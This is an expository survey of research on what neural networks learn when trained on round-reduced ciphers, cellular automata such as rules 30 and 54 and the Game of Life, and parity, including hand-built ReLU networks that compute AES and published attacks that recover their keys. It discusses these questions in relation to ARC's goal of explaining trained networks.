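In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019), the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained networks to distinguish two kinds of ciphertext pair. Half of the pairs came from plaintexts that differed in one particular bit, and the rest came from unrelated plaintexts. The network received only the two ciphertexts, 64 bits in all. It had about 100,000 weights and trained on ten million pairs. Each pair had its own random key, so success on new pairs had to come from a property of the shortened cipher rather than from learning a single key.

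The networks classified 92.9% of new pairs correctly at five rounds, 78.8% at six, 61.6% at seven and 51.4% at eight, where guessing would give 50%. Training from random weights did not work at eight rounds, so Gohr started from the seven-round network and trained it further in stages. In *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023), Bao, Lu and colleagues got the same accuracy by freezing the early layers of a seven-round network and retraining only the last ones. Both methods start from an easier task, as does the curriculum for larger random number generators.

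Gohr compared the networks with a tester that uses a table of the probability of every possible output difference. It calls a pair related if the pair's difference is more likely than it would be for random blocks, and no tester that sees only the difference can do better. This tester scored 91.1%, 75.8%, 59.1% and 51.2%, so the networks beat it at every length.

In another test, Gohr took related pairs and XORed both ciphertexts of each pair with the same random number. This leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the table gives the same result for the altered pairs as for the originals. The five-round network, without retraining, distinguished altered pairs from originals 70.7% of the time, so it was using something besides the difference. Gohr could not say what this extra information was, and Speck's designers had published the cipher without an analysis of possible attacks.

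### What the network had learned

In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), Benamira, Gerault and colleagues looked for the extra information in the rounds before the last. They had kept the key for every pair, so they could undo one or two rounds and see the earlier differences. Certain bits of the difference after round three nearly always had the same values in the related pairs that the five-round network classified correctly with the most confidence, but were close to random in the related pairs it confidently misclassified.

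From this they derived a pattern that fixes 12 of the 32 bits after round three. About 88% of related pairs follow it, compared with 1 in 4,096 random differences. The network recognized 99.3% of the related pairs that follow the pattern, which is 87.1% of all related pairs. It recognized 90.4% of all related pairs, so the pattern does not account for about 3% of related pairs that the network recognized.

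The choice of input difference also suggested that the earlier rounds matter. A cryptanalyst would normally prefer another input difference, which has a more likely path through five rounds, but a network trained on it reached only 75.9% accuracy. Benamira and colleagues believe that the original difference works better because it spreads less in the first three or four rounds.

They then built a tester without a neural network. For each of the 4,096 settings of the relevant key bits, it undoes the last round and looks up the resulting differences in a table made from ten million pairs. It then averages the probabilities. The tester almost matched the network's accuracy at five and six rounds. At seven rounds it scored 60.3%, which is most of the network's accuracy but closes slightly less than half of the gap between Gohr's table and the network.

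Benamira and colleagues also replaced the network piece by piece. Most of the units in its first layer computed simple logical functions of the ciphertext bits. They replaced the middle layers with about 150 small probability tables and the last layers with a set of decision trees, which gave 92.3% accuracy at five rounds. Decision trees applied directly to the ciphertexts reached only 76.3%, so the tables were an important part of the explanation. But the researchers needed the trained network to find out which bits each table should cover.

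Benamira and colleagues described their result as full interpretability, and suggested that the network relied on linear relations among the bits of earlier differences. Bao and colleagues disagreed that the result was fully interpretable, because the form of the extra information was still unclear. They pointed out that anyone can calculate such linear relations from the full difference table, so the relations can't explain why the network does better than the table.

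Their own explanation starts from the second step of Speck's round. XORing the two halves of a ciphertext cancels the last round key and leaves the right half from before that round, rotated by two places. That half is one of the two numbers in the last addition, so anyone with the ciphertext can compute it without the key.

The 4-bit example shows why this helps. Adding an unknown number to 0100 and 0101 keeps their difference at 0001 if the number is even and changes it otherwise, so the difference stays the same half the time. A tester that knows the number was odd can rule out a related pair if it sees a difference of 0001. In Speck, too, knowing certain bits of the right half can double the probability of an output difference or reduce it to zero.

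This also explains an odd result of Benamira and colleagues. They generated random pairs with the output differences most common among the recognized pairs. A tester that used only the difference would have accepted them all, but for most of these differences the network accepted about 75%. Bao and colleagues took the rejection of the other quarter as a sign of a rule involving two bits.

To test the explanation, they hid the relation between the two halves of each ciphertext and trained a new six-round network. Its accuracy was 75.6%, down from 79.1% and almost the same as the difference table's. Adding their rules to the table improved it at five, six and seven rounds, but adding them to a trained network's scores did not help, probably because the network had already learned the rules or something equivalent.

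These rules can be derived from the definition of Speck alone, and mathematicians had already described similar constraints on addition. Yet the cipher had been public for six years when a network first exploited this pattern, and people took another four years to write down the rules.

### How much is explained

Bao and colleagues combined the known right half with the difference table for a cipher one round shorter. Their calculation slightly outperforms the network at every cipher length.

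| Rounds | Difference table | Gohr's network | Benamira and colleagues' tester | Bao and colleagues' calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | not tested | 51.9% |

A separate calculation, which averages over possible last-round keys, comes within 0.1 percentage points of theirs at every length. Both are therefore probably close to the best that any tester can do without using the way Speck derives its round keys. If so, the network is accurate because it learned most of what can be learned from a ciphertext pair.

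The network's mistakes are harder to explain. At five rounds, the tester that Benamira and colleagues built gives the same answer as the network on 97.6% of pairs. Two testers of this accuracy with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 87%, so these two mostly fail on the same pairs, though this may be partly because some related pairs look random to any good tester. At seven rounds, the network mistakes 30.1% of random pairs for related ones, and their tester mistakes 34.8%. Running the network on about a hundred random pairs would predict its error rate at least as well as the tester does. The calculation by Bao and colleagues comes within a percentage point of the network's error rate at seven rounds but is off by almost four points at eight.

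The table-based classifier is also much larger than the network. It needs 32.5 gigabytes of memory, mostly for the difference table, while the network's 100,000 weights take up about 0.4 megabytes at 32 bits each. It takes about 44 seconds to classify a million pairs on one processor thread, compared with 12 for the network. It is therefore not an efficient explanation by ARC's standard, even though the rules behind it fit on a page. One could leave out the table and recompute it from the cipher's definition, but that would take far longer than running the network.

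Explaining these networks also took considerable work. *SoK*, a 2024 review of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, lists nine peer-reviewed works on the subject, including Gohr's own. One of them found that a network with a single main block is about as accurate at seven and eight rounds as Gohr's ten-block version, so most of the layers in his version added little accuracy.

The pattern also depends on the cipher. Benamira and colleagues trained a network on three rounds of a toy AES with 16-bit blocks. The network scored 61.0%, slightly below the 62.3% of a difference table made from the same number of pairs, and seemed to use only differences. On a 32-bit version, their networks learned nothing significant.

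### The state of the work in 2026

For years, eight rounds remained the limit for networks on this task. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the first improvement since 2019, a network that works at nine of the 22 rounds. They transform the ciphertexts before giving them to the network, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Networks can work at more rounds if the two encryptions also use keys with a chosen difference. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* gives 11 rounds as the record for Speck in that setting.

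Many newer accuracy figures are not comparable with Gohr's. *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) explains that recent networks often receive several ciphertext pairs at once, so each answer uses more data.

Some researchers now use networks to find candidate patterns, which they then restate in ordinary cryptanalytic terms. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis*, did this for patterns that appear only across a set of related blocks. They warn that a network may pick up a mixture of features instead of the kind under study, and they designed their training data to reduce this. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) are among those still studying the Speck networks themselves, in *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*.

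### Full-length ciphers and hashes

Networks have almost always failed to detect patterns in ciphers with all their rounds, as they must if the ciphers are secure. Gerault and colleagues mention a 2012 study that could not distinguish the output of modern ciphers in secure modes from random data. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* tested four networks on each of 18 combinations of two ciphers, drawn from AES, ChaCha20 and the older DES, and none did significantly better than chance.

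A null result means more if the same method can detect a faint pattern where one exists, and in this study it could. The old cipher RC4 outputs zero as its second byte about twice as often as it should. A tester using only this flaw would score about 50.2%. The networks scored between 50.12% and 50.16%, far beyond what luck would explain with millions of test examples.

The networks also failed to detect an obvious weakness in plain RSA. In one test, each example was a number encrypted with plain RSA, followed by either the same number or an unrelated one, unencrypted. Anyone with the public key can tell whether the numbers match by encrypting the second and comparing the results. The networks weren't given the key and scored about 50%. Their failure on a cipher therefore shows only that they found no pattern in the data they were given.

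The evidence on hashes is less formal. In 2019, Goncharov trained a network on several common hashes and succeeded only with versions cut to very few rounds. In an informal experiment on SHA-256, which has 64 rounds, small models distinguished its output from random data almost perfectly with up to three rounds and did no better than chance with four or more. With four million examples of the full hash, the experiment found no signal above about 0.2%.

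By contrast, *Neural Stringology Based Cryptanalysis of EChaCha20* (2026) reports 54% accuracy on a variant of ChaCha20 with all 20 rounds. If that accuracy were real, the cipher would be broken, and a few thousand fresh sequences would be enough to confirm it. Gerault and colleagues found severe methodological errors even in some peer-reviewed papers in this field. Until someone repeats the result on fresh data, a flaw in the experiment is the more likely explanation.

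## Networks trained on simple rules with complex output

Unlike a cipher, a cellular automaton has no secret key hiding its rule. The rule can be as short as eight bits, yet applying it repeatedly can produce output that networks fail to predict. The number of repetitions corresponds to the number of rounds in a cipher. Because anyone can read the rule, the remaining question is what a network has learned when it predicts the output only partly.

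### Rules of eight bits

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next value to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Each rule is named by its eight output bits, read as a binary number.

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
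|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next value under rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If rule 54 starts from a single 1, that cell and its neighbors form the pattern 010, so the cell stays 1. The pattern is 001 for the cell on its left and 100 for the cell on its right, so both become 1. Every other cell has the pattern 000 and stays 0. In the next step, the middle cell has the pattern 111 and becomes 0.

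| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000100000 |
| 1 | 00001110000 |
| 2 | 00010001000 |
| 3 | 00111011100 |
| 4 | 01000100010 |

A repeating background is already forming, with the block 1000 in even steps and 1110 in odd steps. Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54*, cataloged the objects that move through this background, which are called gliders. The simplest is a fault line where the two versions of the background meet. This is part of a longer row with such a fault in the middle:

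| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100010001011101110 |
| 1 | 110111011100010001 |
| 2 | 001000100010111011 |

After two steps, the whole pattern has moved two places to the right. A matching glider moves left at the same speed, two others stay where they are, and a larger pattern called a glider gun repeats every 32 steps. Someone who spots the gliders in a row can predict their positions 48 steps later without computing the steps in between, as long as the gliders don't collide. The eight bits determine all of this behavior, though none of it is stated explicitly in them.

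### Predicting 48 steps ahead

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with one to nine layers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given only the starting state. They first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row, so that the starting states were typical of the rule. They trained the networks on fresh examples, then estimated the epiplexity (the length of the best model that runs within a time limit) and the time-bounded entropy (what that model still can't predict) of 100 million tokens of final states.

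| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches the optimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The result for rule 15 is easy to explain because the network only has to learn to copy values from a fixed distance. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value. Every second step undoes the reversal, so after 48 steps each cell holds the value that started 48 places to its left (the ends of the row are joined).

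Under rule 30, a cell's next value is its left neighbor XOR (itself OR its right neighbor). After 48 steps, a cell can depend on the entire starting row. A simple program can predict rule 30 perfectly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 table lookups, even though the flat loss curve looks like the one a secure pseudorandom generator would produce. In other experiments by Finzi and colleagues, transformers learned to run rule 30 for four or eight steps without error. The failure at 48 steps shows only that these networks could not learn that many steps at once.

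This also affects what the epiplexity figures mean. The best model could be a program that applies the eight-bit rule in a loop. If each cell is one token, this program needs about 5 billion lookups for the 100 million tokens. Running even the smallest network on them takes over 100 times as many operations. So the true epiplexity and time-bounded entropy should be tiny for all three rules.

Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to transformers as a source of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but it reverses the result for rules 30 and 54. Their figures are better read as estimates of how much transformers can learn from the data. Such estimates are still useful for explaining a transformer's weights.

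### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

The simplest estimate treats training as a way to send data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode each batch of data, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch, so their networks stay identical. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve.

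If the sender had used the finished network from the start, the data alone would have taken fewer bits. The estimate attributes the difference to the network:

estimated length of the model = sum over batches of (loss on the batch before training on it − loss of the final network on it)

For example, suppose the loss starts at 1 bit per cell and falls in a straight line to 0.6 bits over 10 million cells. The area above the final loss is 2 million bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line to zero over 100,000 cells, the area is 50,000 bits, and if it never falls, the area is zero. These invented curves roughly correspond to rules 54, 15 and 30, respectively. The estimate is high only when the loss falls substantially over many cells.

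Finzi and colleagues warn that this method isn't rigorous. Both terms in the subtraction are only upper limits on the length of the shortest possible description, so their difference could be too high or too low. And even if a program of the estimated length could reproduce the network, it might exceed the time limit. They recommend the method for rough estimates and for ranking datasets.

For the automata, Finzi and colleagues used a stricter method, which *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. A teacher network learns from real data. A student network generates its own possible training examples, and the teacher chooses among them. Only these choices need recording, and each takes few bits when teacher and student already agree. Anyone with the record can repeat the student's training and get exactly the same network. The length of the record doesn't depend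 on the number of weights. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than this length, but the two measures correlated well in the comparisons by Finzi and colleagues.

The record does compress the student, but rebuilding the student requires training it again, which ARC's time limit rules out. The record is also a list of choices among random examples, so nobody could tell from reading it whether the network tracks gliders. Epiplexity estimates how much structure a network has learned but doesn't identify any of that structure.

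### Running rule 30 backward

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on pairs of rule 30 states eight steps apart. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later state from the earlier one, but not when predicting the earlier state from the later one.

In ordinary information theory, a pair of values has the same total information whichever value is described first. Finzi and colleagues proved that this does not hold for observers with limited computing time when the pair is the input and output of a one-way permutation of the n-bit strings. Describing the output first and then the input takes more bits than the reverse order, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. They note that rule 30 is believed to be one-way.

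That belief can't be right for this task, because the network sees the entire final row. Rearranging the rule gives

left neighbor = new value XOR (cell OR right neighbor)

Someone who guesses two adjacent cells of the previous row can therefore work out the next cell to the left, then the one after that, and so on around the ring. If the guess was wrong, the calculation usually contradicts it on returning to the start. There are only four possible guesses for each step, so eight steps lead back to at most 4^8 = 65,536 rows, however long the row is. (Rule 30 isn't a permutation either, since a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both become all 0s.)

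The experiment shows that learning can be much harder in one direction than in the other, but the networks failed at a task that a short program can do. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is infeasible to find, even when the loss levels off well above the optimum.

### More structure than the rule contains

In another test with rule 30, networks saw a starting row of 32 cells with up to five missing and had to predict the row four steps later. With h cells missing, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the best achievable loss is h bits for the whole final row. The networks reached this loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h.

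Finzi and colleagues say this is consistent with a network that runs every possible starting row forward and discards those that conflict with the final cells seen so far. The program that made the data only applies the rule and deletes a few cells. The estimated epiplexity rose with the number of missing cells, which fits the idea that the network had to learn a procedure that program does not contain.

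Finzi and colleagues use "emergence" for a related effect of repeating a rule. Two observers, one with much more computing time than the other, may need equally long models to predict a single step. Over many steps, the observer with more time can still apply the rule repeatedly, but the other needs a longer model because it has to learn what kinds of objects appear, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. The formal definition requires this difference in model length to grow without limit as the system gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that any particular automaton meets it.

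They looked for the effect by training transformers to predict the state rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final state directly, while others also had to write out intermediate states. With small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, networks that wrote out a state every four steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out a state every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage over direct prediction.

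Finzi and colleagues infer that the direct networks learned about gliders and collisions, and that the others learned to apply the rule. The loss and description length make this inference reasonable, but neither measure shows what is in the weights. The networks that wrote out intermediate states were also trained on those states, so they had more to learn from as well as more time to compute.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the learned structure is real. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) reports that language models trained on automata with more complex behavior did better on later tasks. The models must have learned something useful beyond the automaton, though not necessarily a representation of gliders.

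### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano revised his conjecture in 2022 because a short rule can require a long explanation. His example for ARC was Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Christiano estimates that the rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but an explanation of some correlation might depend on how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. A search limited to explanations no longer than the rules could miss that explanation.

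ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a smaller case. In Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square farther along a diagonal every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 squares apart on such a diagonal. In the example, each sensor detects a live cell in 0.1% of steps. If the detections were independent, A would detect a live cell and B would detect one 100 steps later in 0.0001% of steps, but this happens in 0.01%.

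Scientists who see only the readings train a network to reproduce them. ARC assumes the network fills a grid with random cells, 10% of them alive, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would detect. An explanation that treats all cells as independent predicts no correlation. Adding the chance that a glider appears and hits nothing on its way raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is much closer but still too low.

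Christiano responds to the problem of length by arguing that gliders can cause a large correlation only if they appear often in the network's simulation. An explainer that uses as much compute to watch random cells as the network uses to simulate them will find gliders about as quickly as the network produces them, so the explanation can be longer than the rules without taking much compute to find.

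The reply also works for most larger patterns. At 10% density, even a typical arrangement of 250 cells has a probability of only about 2^−117 of appearing at a given place in the starting grid. If a pattern that large matters in practice, it must grow out of something smaller and more common, and a simulation would show that too. (A network could also store a rare pattern in its weights and insert it deliberately, but then the explainer could look for it there.)

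### Does the reply work for networks trained on rule 54?

The reply works only if the network simulates the automaton. Networks that predict one step at a time can do this, sometimes exactly. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network on single steps of rule 110, an automaton that can carry out any computation, and measured 100% accuracy in predicting the next step.

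Even when a network simulates the rule it was trained on, that rule may not explain everything the network does. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained networks on Life on an 8 × 8 grid with joined edges. They counted a prediction as correct only if all 512 cells in the next eight states were right. A convolutional network, which looks at small neighborhoods of the grid, was correct every time. A small transformer that tracked positions as if the grid were one long line was correct 39.1% of the time, and 95% of its errors fell on the 28 border cells. Giving it two-dimensional positions, without changing the number of weights, raised its accuracy to 100%. The border errors came from how the transformer represented positions, and nobody could have learned this from the rules of Life.

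The networks that predicted rule 54 directly are harder to explain because their output contains no intermediate states. They might still compute some of these states internally. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) proposes a way to check this in a recurrent network, which repeatedly updates an internal state. If the network was trained to predict only the fourth state of Life, one can feed its earlier internal states into the part that normally produces the answer and see whether the first three states of Life appear. The paper reports that internal states can be highly readable on a simple task. No one seems to have tried anything similar on the rule 54 networks.

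If those networks don't simulate the automaton, the explainer can. Simulating one example takes 3,072 lookups, which is less computation than running even the smallest network. An explainer that didn't know the rule could test all 256 rules on a few examples. Finding the gliders of rule 54 is therefore easy, and the catalog by Martínez and colleagues already describes them.

But these are the gliders in the data. The network's loss on rule 54 was well above zero, so it had missed some of the structure, and it may have used approximations that no catalog lists. An estimator has to predict how often this network gets a cell wrong, but simulating the automaton gives only the right answers. In ARC's example, finding the gliders explains the network because they appear in its own computation. If a network uses approximations instead, someone still has to find them in the weights.

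Christiano's broader argument might apply here, because training found the shortcuts with limited compute and an explainer could follow each step. But that argument assumes that a small change to the weights never requires a large change to the explanation, and the glider example gives no reason to believe this about shortcuts. These networks don't refute the conjecture either, since nobody has tried and failed to explain one.

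The catalog would make an attempt fairly easy to start. Researchers could move a single glider in the starting row and check whether the network's prediction changes in the right places, then repeat the test for each kind of glider and collision at different stages of training. If each fall in the loss coincided with the network starting to predict a new kind of glider or collision correctly, these objects would explain much of what it had learned. A fall in the loss without such a match would mean the network was using regularities that people studying rule 54 have not described.

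## Networks that compute a cipher correctly

The transformers trained on rule 54 got some cells wrong, so the rule alone could not explain their output. A network that computes AES without error looks easier to explain. The cipher and the key determine its output on every 128-bit block, so "it computes AES with this key" seems to be a complete explanation. Nobody appears to have trained such a network, but cryptographers have built one by hand.

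### Building AES from simple units

Any digital circuit can be copied into a network gate by gate. With ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and inputs that are exactly 0 or 1,

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

XOR(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

and NOT is simply 1 − x. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, used units like these to build complete block ciphers, including AES-128 with all ten rounds. One of them, the cryptographer Adi Shamir, explains the construction in a talk with the same title.

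Its main tool is the "corner function", a single unit that outputs 1 for one pattern of bits and 0 for every other pattern. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) picks out 101. Adding corner functions together can produce any table with a few input bits. In AES, only the S-box, which replaces each byte with another, needs such a table, because XORs can do everything else. Each of the S-box's eight output bits is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible input bytes, so the whole table takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 units.

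AES-128 applies the S-box to 16 bytes in each of ten rounds, which takes 160 copies of the S-box and 163,840 units in total. Each unit has eight incoming weights, a constant and an outgoing weight, so the S-boxes alone need about 1.6 million numbers, over five times as many as the network with 300,000 weights has. But the copies are identical, so a description of one copy and the 160 locations would be far shorter. The faster version of the code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) encrypts 10,000 blocks in about 3.5 milliseconds.

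### Inputs that are not bits

A network accepts any real numbers as inputs, including 0.3 and −7. On such inputs, Shamir remarks, this one "computes something weird".

The XOR unit above computes |x − y|, the distance between two numbers. Another unit, x + y − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1), also computes XOR correctly for all four combinations of bits. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. A network built from the first unit and one built from the second would encrypt all 2^128 blocks identically, but could behave very differently on inputs between 0 and 1. AES is defined only on bits, so its definition can't be used to predict what either network does with such inputs.

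This difference can reveal the key. AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k, which the network does by computing |x − k|. An attacker can find k without seeing the weights by setting x slightly above 0, then below 0 by the same amount. If k is 0, |x − k| is the same both times, so the network's final outputs are identical. If k is 1, |x − k| is slightly below 1 the first time and slightly above 1 the second, and the final outputs usually differ. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole key. In the demonstration included with the code, 512 pairs of inputs were enough. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports a similar attack that recovered all 1,000 random keys tested at each of the three standard key lengths.

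Forcing all inputs into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can still move all eight bits of a byte slightly toward 0.5. The S-box's outputs all stay unchanged only if they are all 0, which happens for just one S-box input, 01010010. By trying all 256 values of a plaintext byte, the attacker finds the one that the key turns into 01010010. XORing that plaintext byte with 01010010 gives eight bits of the key. Recovering all 16 bytes of the key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of inputs, whereas an attacker who could only use inputs of exactly 0 or 1 would have to break AES itself.

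Rounding every input to a bit would stop these attacks, but Shamir points out that no continuous network can do this perfectly. Some inputs between those it rounds to 0 and those it rounds to 1 must give intermediate values. Gerault and colleagues therefore round inputs below about 1/3 to 0 and inputs above about 2/3 to 1. If any input lies between these limits, the network outputs only zeros, and the output fades smoothly toward zero as an input approaches either limit. They proved that real-valued inputs then reveal no more about the key than exact bits do. A short description does cover this version on every real input: it rounds the inputs, applies AES, and fades the output by a known amount.

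The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computer arithmetic has limited precision. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) found an input value that the protected network fails to round to a bit as a result. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits. They used it to recover the first round key, which is the entire key in AES-128, with 128 chosen inputs. An extra limit on the inputs blocks their attack, but it is not known whether the whole construction is secure at finite precision. An explanation that is correct for a network's formula can therefore be wrong for the program that runs it.

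ARC's matching sampling principle concerns only inputs that are strings of bits, so in-between values don't matter when the cipher is the whole network. But if the cipher is part of a larger network, its inputs come from earlier layers and may not be exact bits. To predict what the larger network does, someone would then have to know which XOR unit the cipher uses.

### Weights that training does not find

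If AES is secure, ordinary training on blocks and their encryptions can't reach these weights. Shamir reports that people have tried this several times, and that the networks memorized their examples but didn't generalize.

Training can also miss a solution when no secret is involved. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a list of operations, drawn from a set of 60, into a single equivalent operation. For one set, a circuit of fixed depth can always compute the answer, but networks that had to answer directly were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 operations. *Ceiling of a Task* concludes that training did not find the circuit.

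Parity is simple enough to show why this happens. Someone secretly chooses k of n input bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. This function is insecure because each labeled example is a linear equation in n unknowns, and standard algebra (Gaussian elimination) finds the chosen bits from slightly more than n examples.

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that gets 31 of the 32 chosen positions right is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is nearly correct. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, and the average gradient is almost the same for all of them. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that small errors in the gradient can easily obscure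 these tiny differences.

Gradient descent can still succeed when k is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, with k from two to four and n at most 30. Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of a run, then rose suddenly. No network succeeded unusually early in a million runs, which suggests that training was not a random search ending in a lucky guess. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights on the relevant bits had been growing all along, so an explainer that followed the weights could have seen the solution forming before the accuracy changed.

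### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data also include the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki split the chosen bits into pairs and took the XOR of each pair, then paired up the results, and so on until one bit remained. For 32 chosen bits, this gives 31 values, the last of which is the label. The network had to learn to predict all of them.

Each of these values is the XOR of two earlier ones, so the XOR of all three is always 0. With a wrong pair, the XOR is 0 only half the time. Among 64 input bits there are just 2,016 pairs, and the right one is easy to identify from 100,000 examples. The gradient compares all the pairs at once. Kim and Suzuki proved that, with enough examples, a single gradient step is enough to learn any parity this way.

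In an experiment with 64-bit inputs and 32 chosen bits, a network trained only on final answers learned nothing in 350 epochs. A network given the correct earlier steps while learning each new step solved the problem. When a network had to build on its own earlier steps, it learned some of them but never the final answer, because early mistakes carried into all the later steps. With an added check that blocked unreliable steps, it learned the final answer too.

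Intermediate steps alone don't always help. In experiments from *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), the gradient vanished when a one-layer transformer trained only on the steps of a parity calculation. The researchers had to add a term to the loss that first pushed the network toward an easier problem. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect steps to help. Its mathematical guarantee on learning the parity of all the input bits is much better with steps than without.

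A network can also learn to do the steps internally. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-layer transformer to compute the parity of 16 out of 30 input bits. The training data first showed every step of the calculation, then hid the steps one level at a time. By the end, the network received only the input bits and computed the parity in a single pass, with 100% accuracy on validation examples.

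The attention weights show how it does this. For each of the 15 XORs in the calculation, the network attends almost entirely to the two values it must combine. Anyone can read the 15 pairs from the weights and work out the secret choice of bits. An estimator could also use the pairs to predict the average answer over all inputs with a given beginning. That average is one half unless the beginning includes all 16 chosen bits. By ARC's standard, this is close to a complete explanation of a trained network.

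But Huang and colleagues had built in much of the structure. They assigned each level of the calculation to a layer in advance, limited which positions each step could read, and supplied the formula for XORing two bits. Training only had to find the right pairs. The same calculation could be harder to recognize in an ordinary transformer.

A network that does the steps internally also needs enough layers. In a harder version of their task, He and colleagues gave their networks the correct running result after every operation but required them to answer in one pass. Networks with two layers failed after about 8 operations, those with four layers after about 30, and those with eight layers after about 110. Networks that wrote out every intermediate result were correct at every length tested, up to 128 operations. AES has a fixed number of rounds, so a network with enough layers has room for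 the whole calculation.

None of these experiments used a cipher, but the same approach should work for AES. Suppose someone with the key records the state of the cipher after every small operation, for a million blocks. The first operation XORs the key into the block, so one example is enough to reveal the key. Each S-box has only 256 possible inputs, and each input appears about 3,900 times. A network could learn every operation separately from these records, without having to learn the whole cipher at once. This would not break AES, because an attacker never sees the intermediate states.

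However, an explainer working alongside the training would see them. The records that make the cipher learnable also contain the key and a worked example of each operation. The explainer would therefore know what to look for in the weights, but would still have to check how they carry out those operations.

### Starting from a network that contains a program

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with nearly the same accuracy. Their result requires training on one example at a time, starting from specially chosen weights.

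Those starting weights make the network work like a general-purpose computer that uses some of its weights as memory. Each training example changes the memory as the chosen learning algorithm would. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and a single starting network can work for every problem that is learnable within a given polynomial limit on time and examples. Such a network can learn parities of any size because an efficient algorithm for learning them exists.

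Training one example at a time is essential. If each step instead averages the gradient over all possible inputs and adds a tiny amount of noise, no starting network can learn parities in fewer than about 2^(n/10) steps. Averaging removes the details of individual examples that an algorithm like Gaussian elimination needs.

The theorem is a poor guide to ordinary training, which starts from random weights that contain no such program. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that a randomly initialized network can't learn a function in a reasonable number of steps if the function is almost uncorrelated with what such networks compute before training. The theorem also doesn't help with AES under a hidden key, because no efficient algorithm can learn that function if AES is secure.

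ARC's "train and explain" principle covers every training algorithm, including gradient descent from these special starting weights. An explainer that worked for all of those runs would have to handle any efficient learning program. Gradient descent alone therefore doesn't guarantee that networks are easier to explain than programs in general. If they are easier, the reason must be how people usually set up and train them.

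### Checking that a network equals the cipher

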